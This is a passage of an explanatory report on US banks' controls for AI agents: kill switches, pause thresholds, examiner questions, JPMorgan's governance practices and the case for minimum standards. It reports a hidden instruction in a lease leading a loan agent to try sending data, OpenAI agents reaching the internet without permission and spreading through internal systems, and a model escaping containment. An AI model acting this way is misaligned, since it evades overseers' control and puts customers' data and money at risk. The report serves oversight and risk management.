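The bank therefore needs four extra officers to keep up, and should arrange their access to the loan system in advance. If an older program could collect the documents and credit reports, each file would take only 35 minutes, and four officers in total would finish 54 of the 55 files.

If the bank has only two officers, it has to choose which files to handle first. A bakery whose oven supplier will hold the price until Wednesday should go ahead of one planning to buy next spring. The bank should also tell applicants about the delay, because some may be waiting for replies to messages that nobody is reading.

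Before restarting the agent, the bank should meet these conditions:

- Staff know what caused the problem, or have removed the permission that made it possible.
- They have ended every process the agent started and replaced every credential it could have seen.
- The agent starts without its saved notes, which could contain the hidden instruction.
- In a test environment, it handles the same lease without trying to send the list.
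- Someone outside the lending team approves the restart, since the head of lending is under pressure to clear the backlog.

The agent would then begin with a few files, and officers would approve every action. Its normal limits would slow the recovery. If the bank caps it at 2,000 actions a day, enough for 50 files, new applications would use the whole allowance, leaving none for the backlog. Raising the cap to 2,400 would allow 10 more files a day, so a backlog of 38 files would take four working days to clear.

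### The Wolters Kluwer survey

The best-known figure on banks' readiness comes from Wolters Kluwer's survey. American Banker overstated the company's finding when it reported in a headline that 72% of banks lack kill switches for AI models or ways to report their failures.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April. Their banks ranged from less than $1 billion to more than $50 billion in assets, and about 61% of respondents were directors, vice presidents or top executives. When asked which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for, about 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, 34% chose kill-switch protocols, and the other 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

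Respondents had to name a weakest area, so their answers did not show whether a bank had a kill switch. A banker might choose kill switches even if the bank had a good one, because the other three areas were better, or might choose regulatory reporting even if the bank had no kill switch. But in a press release on 28 May, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

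The percentages are also shares of respondents rather than banks, and several respondents could work at the same bank. The 34% would have a margin of error of about six points even if the sample were random, and Wolters Kluwer doesn't explain how it recruited the respondents.

The question covered AI models in general, including credit scores and fraud models. In a separate question on agents, 33% named lending as the area where automation without enough human oversight posed the greatest risk, and 30% named collections, the recovery of overdue debts. The survey therefore gives no figure for how many banks can stop an agent.

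Wolters Kluwer didn't ask why banks felt unprepared, so the explanations come from people American Banker interviewed. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, said banks are expanding AI much faster than their arrangements for governing it and responding to incidents, and Chabria agreed. Duffus also said banks need to press suppliers to provide kill switches and report failures. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, said most institutions haven't defined what abnormal behavior looks like, so nobody would know when to use a kill switch. These explanations are plausible, but all three work for companies that sell software or advice.

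### Who decides, and on what evidence

The Daily Record reports that supervisors were already asking banks about kill switches in June. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights argues that banks must assign the authority to stop an AI system before an incident, because a model can repeat a fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern. Meghji writes in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that a bank still debating whether it can turn off a model has already lost control of it.

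Once the analyst on duty has paused an agent, its owner and a risk officer can decide whether to shut it down fully. The analyst shouldn't face criticism for a reasonable pause that turns out to be unnecessary, or the next analyst will hesitate.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the cost of each mistake. A simple rule is:

**Pause if p × H > C**

Here *p* is the probability that the problem is real, *H* is the harm the agent would do while staff investigate, and *C* is the cost of the pause. The costs in the table are invented and assume the investigation takes an hour.

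| Agent | Cost of pause | Harm if the problem is real | Pause if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan agent | $300 | $10,000 | 3% |
| Fraud agent without a backup | $50,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| Fraud agent with a tested backup | $5,000 | $100,000 | 5% |

If 8% of alerts are real, as in one of the earlier monitoring examples, the bank should pause the loan agent on a typical alert, but should pause the fraud agent only if there is a backup for it. A tested backup keeps the work going and also lets staff pause an agent on weaker evidence.

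Staff may badly underestimate the probability or the harm. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Axios reports that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 19 July, agents exploited a flaw in a machine beneath their test environment and spread from there into OpenAI's systems.

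A month before the alert, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission. It is unclear whether the on-call staff knew this. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The June decision may have looked better at the time than it does now that the outcome is known, but pausing an evaluation is usually far less disruptive than stopping a bank's fraud screening.

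A bank can rely less on judgment by deciding in advance that certain events, such as any use of an officer's password, will automatically pause the agent. OpenAI now uses a similar trigger in training, stopping the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a rare figure for how fast a company can stop an AI system. OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. At 10 actions a minute, the loan agent could take about six more in that time.

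The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. Goryachev reports that the process OpenAI described on 2 September gave staff 30 minutes to verify an automated alert, with fully automatic shutdown as the eventual goal. In 30 minutes the loan agent could take 300 actions, so it would reach its cap of 200 before staff finished checking. A bank with similar delays would gain much more by speeding up the decision than by speeding up the shutdown itself.

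A bank also has less control over the model than OpenAI does. It usually can't halt the supplier's computers, but it can close its own connection to the model, which may take only a second or two. Closing the connection doesn't recall an email, reverse a payment or stop a conventional program the agent has already started.

A halt can also fail. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI could pause training, but a bank can't pause its customers' payments for days. A bank's drills should therefore time how long the agent takes to stop, and also how long staff take to end the last leftover process and take over the work. For the loan agent, the gateway might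 cut the connection in seconds, while the four extra officers might not arrive until the next morning.

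## How the rules differ from bank to bank, and what supervisors ask of all

Federal supervisors ask about kill switches for agents when they examine a bank, but they have no rule requiring a bank to have one or to time its drills. Every bank faces those questions and is subject to older banking laws that apply whatever software it uses. Beyond that, each bank decides for itself, and few have published what they decided.

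### What examiners ask

Three agencies conduct most bank examinations. The OCC supervises national banks, including the main banks of JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC divide the state-chartered banks between them.

The fullest account of their questions is a Reuters report from June, published as The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. According to three unnamed people, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, identity checks on customers and sanctions screening. One of the three said AI comes up in every examination. The questions fall into four areas:

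- **Access.** Examiners ask whether an AI tool can reach or infer data beyond its authorized limits. Inference is the harder problem. The invented loan agent has no access to medical records, but it could guess that the bakery's owner is ill from payments to a clinic.
- **Human oversight.** They ask who has the authority to intervene.
- **Shutdown.** They ask about kill switches and about plans for continuing the work if a system fails.
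- **Suppliers.** They ask how a bank makes sure that its suppliers, and the suppliers' own subcontractors, meet the bank's standards. One source said they also ask how the bank would leave a supplier that had a safety breach.

Leaving a supplier takes a bank longer than switching off an agent. If the loan agent moved to another company's model, the bank would have to test it again and start a new count of error-free emails. An exit plan is much more useful if the bank has already tried the agent on a second model.

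In June the supervisors were gathering information and did not restrict particular uses. The sources said formal guidance might soon be out of date because AI was developing much faster than regulators normally learn and write rules. On 13 October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people.

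### Law, guidance and questions

Supervisors influence banks through several kinds of text, and only some of them are binding.

| Source | Does it cover a bank's own agents? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection and other banking laws | Yes, as they cover anything the bank does | Yes |
| Guidance on model risk, April 2026 | No | No |
| Guidance on outside suppliers, 2023 | Where a supplier provides the model or the agent | No |
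| OCC framework for examiners, November 2026 | Yes | No |
| Questions during an examination | Yes | The bank has to answer, but no rule fixes the right answer |

The laws apply in full to work done by an agent. Fair-lending law, for example, bars a bank from refusing a bakery a loan because of the owner's race, whether an officer or an agent drafted the refusal. Morrison Foerster notes that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation.

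Model-risk guidance, which describes how banks should build, test and monitor the models they rely on, doesn't cover AI agents, though a banker would expect to find rules for them there. The three agencies revised the guidance on 17 April 2026, replacing a version from 2011. The OCC announced that generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, quotes the next sentence of the guidance, under which a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out.

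If the bank calculates the bakery's credit score with a conventional model, the guidance covers the score but not the loan agent that reads it, decides what else to look up and writes the recommendation. Banks therefore have less detailed guidance for the agent, even though it is less predictable than the scoring model.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) adds that supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law.

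The agencies planned to follow the guidance with a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In April the OCC (2026) expected to issue it "in the near future". In August a post by the software vendor CIMCON, *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), reported that the request still had no published timeline. Such a request imposes no duties, but it usually comes before any decision to write rules.

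### The OCC's framework for examiners

For more than six months after April, examiners had neither model-risk guidance that covered agents nor a replacement for it. The OpenAI incident happened during that period. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated 4 November, partly filled the gap by giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI and agents. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, not only systems more intelligent than people.

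The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the loan agent falls somewhere between the two because it can email customers but can't release money.

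Most of the restrictions Reuters reported have a counterpart in the framework. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, before using an agent a bank may write down which data and systems it can reach, what it may do, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The bank may also treat broad permissions as an opening for attackers, and test how it would contain an agent and keep working without it. The framework came out 19 days before Reuters' report on the banks, so some banks may have tightened controls partly to prepare for examinations, though none of Reuters' sources is reported to have said so.

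The framework's force is disputable. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no expectations for banks, and that the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess themselves. But Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Both can be true, because a bank that knows which topics examiners will cover has a good reason to prepare an answer on each, even if it doesn't have to.

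Under the present system, regulators can do more after an agent causes harm than before. If an examiner finds that nobody at the invented bank can stop the loan agent outside office hours, the bank has broken no rule on agents, and the examiner may only raise the matter in discussion. If the agent then emails tax returns to strangers overnight, the agency can treat the missing control as an unsafe practice, and privacy law also applies.

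Some politicians want examiners to be able to press banks harder before that point. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators in October to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks formally, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

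Examiners' knowledge also matters because so much depends on judgment. The council through which the federal agencies coordinate examinations has offered examiners several training sessions on AI, according to Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). The OCC drafted its own framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved the text. The agency expects to update the framework regularly.

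In June, the Treasury Department and the regulators were examining the cybersecurity dangers of Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, and how well prepared financial firms were, The Daily Record reports. They were concerned that such a model could find and exploit weaknesses in banks' old technology. This work adds no rules for in-house agents, but the risks overlap. A bank's own agent, looking for a way around a refusal, might find the same network flaw that an outside attacker could find with Mythos.

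### JPMorgan's published approach

JPMorgan has described its thinking on agents in two documents, in more detail than any other bank named in the reporting. Neither document shows a reaction to the July incident.

The basic rule in the earlier one, a JPMorganChase post from 23 March, is to match safeguards to what an agent can do and how much damage could follow. The bank argues that checks made while building an agent aren't enough and that controls also have to work when the agent acts, because a series of authorized actions can still have an unintended result.

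The post also proposes labeling each piece of data with what it is, how sensitive it is and what the bank may use it for. Every system the data passes through would enforce the label. The label on the bakery's tax return, for instance, could allow its use for this loan and forbid sending it outside the bank. The mail server would then block any outgoing email with the return attached, even if a hidden instruction had led the model to attach it.

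Labels work less well once a model has read the data. If the agent types the bakery's revenue into a new email, the email is new text without a label. The bank could pass the label on to everything the agent writes after opening the tax return, but then the mail server would also block a harmless request for the missing lease. Somebody would have to decide which outputs can safely lose the label, and the post doesn't explain how the bank would do this.

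The second document is the letter of 22 July to the Financial Stability Board, which had asked for comments on its proposed sound practices for AI. JPMorgan Chase lists eight practices for governing agents:

1. Keep agents' actions distinguishable from those of people and ordinary software.
2. Restrict the systems and other agents with which an agent can interact.
3. Give each agent an identity, a clear owner and the least access it needs.
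4. Check each action as it happens, without automatically trusting the agent, its user, the documents it retrieves or other agents.
5. Define when an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or hand over to a person.
6. Test the whole workflow, before and during use.
7. Keep the ability to halt an agent, restrict it or withdraw its access.
8. Name a person who is accountable for it.

The fifth practice is the most specific about human sign-off. A bank sorts actions by their consequences, whether it can reverse them, how sensitive they are and whether they affect anyone outside the bank. The bank forbids some actions, requires approval from one or two people for some, and places additional controls on others. The loan agent could never send a payment. One officer would have to approve its emails, and two might have to approve an unusually large loan.

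JPMorgan accepts that human review has practical limits, especially when several agents work together, and recommends automatic safeguards alongside it. It also suggests studying how often reviewers approve, change or override what agents propose, to find people who approve without reading. For the loan agent, the bank could compare officers who handle similar files. If five officers each change about one recommendation in 20 and a sixth has changed none in 400, the sixth probably isn't reading the recommendations.

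All eight practices are recommendations for a framework that JPMorgan is still building, and many begin with "firms should consider". The letter treats agents in critical services as something for the future. Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, had similarly said at a conference in late 2025 that much work was needed before agents were really established, according to American Banker.

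Banks are reportedly treating agents more like employees, and BNY calls its agents "digital employees". JPMorgan, however, advises against thinking of them as "synthetic employees" and prefers to focus on tracing and controlling what they do.

The difference could affect what an agent can access. An employee's permissions usually follow from the job, so an agent that the bank treats as a loan officer might be able to order a credit report on any current applicant at any time. JPMorgan would have the system check which action is allowed, in what circumstances, on whose authority and with what evidence. The system could allow one report on the bakery after the application arrives and refuse a second an hour later. The two approaches overlap considerably, because both give an agent its own identity and a responsible person.

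### What named banks have disclosed

The table covers in-house agents at banks for which there is some public evidence. "Not given" means the named accounts don't describe the control, though the bank may well have one.

| Bank | Uses | Access | Sign-off | Monitoring | Shutdown | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Smart Cash pilot, which moves customers' money | Recommends least access and a separate check of each action | Recommends one or two approvals for some actions | Recommends watching for access outside an agent's scope | Recommends the ability to halt agents, with a fallback | Bank's post, March 2026 (before the incident); letter, 22 July 2026; pilot reported October 2026 |
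| BNY | Code repair, payment corrections, client inquiries | Own logins; no broad access to company-wide information | Managers approved patches in 2025; staff review payments and replies | Dashboard that includes approval outcomes | Not given | Press reports, 2025; Microsoft, May 2026 (all before the incident) |
| Citigroup | Agents for software developers since July 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | American Banker, late 2025 (before the incident) |
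| Amalgamated Bank | Investigating suspected money laundering, with an agent from FIS | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Projection by the bank and FIS, 2026 |

No entry documents a control that a named bank added to its in-house agents after July. The two fuller rows, on JPMorgan and BNY, are hard to compare. JPMorgan has described controls in general without saying which agents they apply to. The accounts of BNY describe particular agents and the people who check them, but not how the bank would stop an agent.

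Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley are missing because the limits that Daly reports for them apply only to third-party agents.

There is especially little evidence on mid-sized banks, although Reuters' sources said such banks were among those tightening controls. Amalgamated's projection is about speed and doesn't describe any safeguards. Truist, a large regional bank, took part in a conference panel in June, but the panel discussed whether a bank should trust a customer's own agent, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Neither bank can be taken as representative of the thousands of other regional and community banks.

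### Why the rules might differ

No bank has explained publicly why its controls differ from another's, so the reasons here are inferences.

Bank size is one reason the rules differ. John K. Thompson, an adjunct professor at the University of Michigan, told American Banker that there is no widely supported commercial framework for governing agents, so each company has to build its own. He said this takes time and money, and that people who can do it are hard to find.

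Some of these costs barely depend on how many agents a bank runs. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40, less leave. A bank with 500 agents would employ one analyst for every 100 agents, while a bank with 10 agents would employ one for every two. The smaller bank might sensibly run its agents only in office hours, when lending staff can watch them, which would be a cruder rule than the large bank's but not necessarily a weaker one.

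Banks also use agents for different things. Citigroup's developers can have an agent write code in a test environment, and the code moves into daily operations only after a review. BNY's payment agent works on payments that customers are waiting for, so it needs a link to live data and someone to check its corrections quickly. A time limit that hardly affects Citigroup's agent could disrupt BNY's. Many banks may not have faced the harder cases yet. In late 2025 Ravi Khokar of Capgemini told American Banker that about 10% of banks or fewer had put critical work into production with AI.

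Dependence on suppliers probably explains some of the remaining differences. Amalgamated's agent comes from FIS and runs on a model from Anthropic, so the bank relies on two other companies. It can decide which files the agent opens and close the agent's login, but it may need FIS to record each step and Anthropic to announce changes to the model. A large bank that writes its own program around the model controls the part that FIS supplies to Amalgamated, but it still depends on the company that trained the model.

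Banks may also prepare differently because they have different supervisors. The OCC's framework is for OCC examiners, while BNY's main bank has a New York state charter and the Federal Reserve as its federal supervisor. BNY could still use the OCC's list, but the examiners who review BNY don't have to.

Finally, some of the apparent differences may be in how much has been published about each bank's controls. BNY's suppliers have published case studies to sell software, and JPMorgan wrote to the Financial Stability Board to influence the board's advice. A bank with equally good controls may publish nothing about them to avoid helping attackers.

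### The case for common minimum standards

The argument for a common minimum is strongest for companies that sell AI to banks. JPMorgan asks policymakers to expect "baseline minimum controls" from these suppliers, along with enough information for banks to oversee what they buy. A bank can't test a model change it doesn't know about, and a small bank has little power to demand notice from a large AI company.

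A shared standard would also save work. If 100 banks each negotiated with the same five suppliers, they would hold 500 sets of talks about much the same controls. With an agreed minimum, one assessment of each supplier could cover most of the questions, and each bank would only have to ask about its own use.

The argument for holding banks themselves to a minimum standard rests on harm to others. When a faulty agent sends money to the wrong account at another bank, that bank has to help recover it. A bank that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such errors. It may also fear that paying for careful controls will put it at a disadvantage to rivals that skip them. A minimum that applies to every bank removes some of that disadvantage.

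Uncertainty about the rules also burdens banks. In the Capgemini survey that American Banker cited, 96% of respondents named regulation and compliance as a main obstacle to adopting generative AI and agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the April revision left bankers to settle many concerns about agents on their own. It cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps. The growth is less alarming than the percentage suggests, because generative AI was barely in use in 2021 and there can have been few lawsuits then. But it shows that a bank can face legal claims over AI whether or not supervisors have written rules for it.

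### The case for fitting controls to each bank

JPMorgan wants minimum controls for suppliers but opposes a uniform set of controls for all agents. It argues that agents differ in what they can access, how independently they work and how much harm they could do, so firms should choose controls after assessing the risk of each use.

The bank would clearly benefit from this division, which would put firm demands on its suppliers and leave it free to judge its own agents. The position is still defensible, because a fault in a supplier's model can affect every bank that uses it, and none of those banks can repair it. A bank also knows better than a regulator whether its loan agent can email a tax return. The argument is weakest for payments, where one bank's error quickly affects another.

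A detailed rule can also make an agent less safe. If regulators required human approval of every action, the officers in the earlier example would face 2,000 approvals a day and might stop reading them. If regulators required an instant kill switch for a fraud agent but no backup, a bank could comply and still leave payments unchecked once the agent was shut off. And if all banks used identical controls, an attacker who learned to evade one bank's monitoring could evade every bank's.

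Rules also go out of date. The agencies took 15 years to replace their guidance on model risk, whereas an examiner can ask new questions as soon as agents acquire a new ability. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools for making sure AI systems operate safely.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because a minimum standard can specify a result and leave the method open. Supervisors could require every bank to keep a list of its agents, name an owner for each, give each its own identity, hold records the agents can't change, and prove in a drill that it can stop them. JPMorgan's letter and the OCC's framework already include most of these measures, but neither makes them mandatory. A firm "should consider" a measure in the letter, and a bank "may" take it in the framework.

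Such a minimum would barely hamper a careful bank, and it would give examiners something to enforce before an accident. Numerical limits are much harder to standardize. A rule that a bank must be able to stop any agent within five minutes would be stricter than necessary for an agent that only reads public documents, but too lax for one that can release funds, since the Binance thieves emptied five wallets of XRP in four minutes.

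Federal agencies spent the year placing agents outside their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The agencies could act without a new law by issuing the request for information they promised in April. If they asked banks how many agents they run, how often they have had to stop one and how long it took, they could use the figures to set a minimum standard. At present they would have to base it mainly on banks' own descriptions of their plans.
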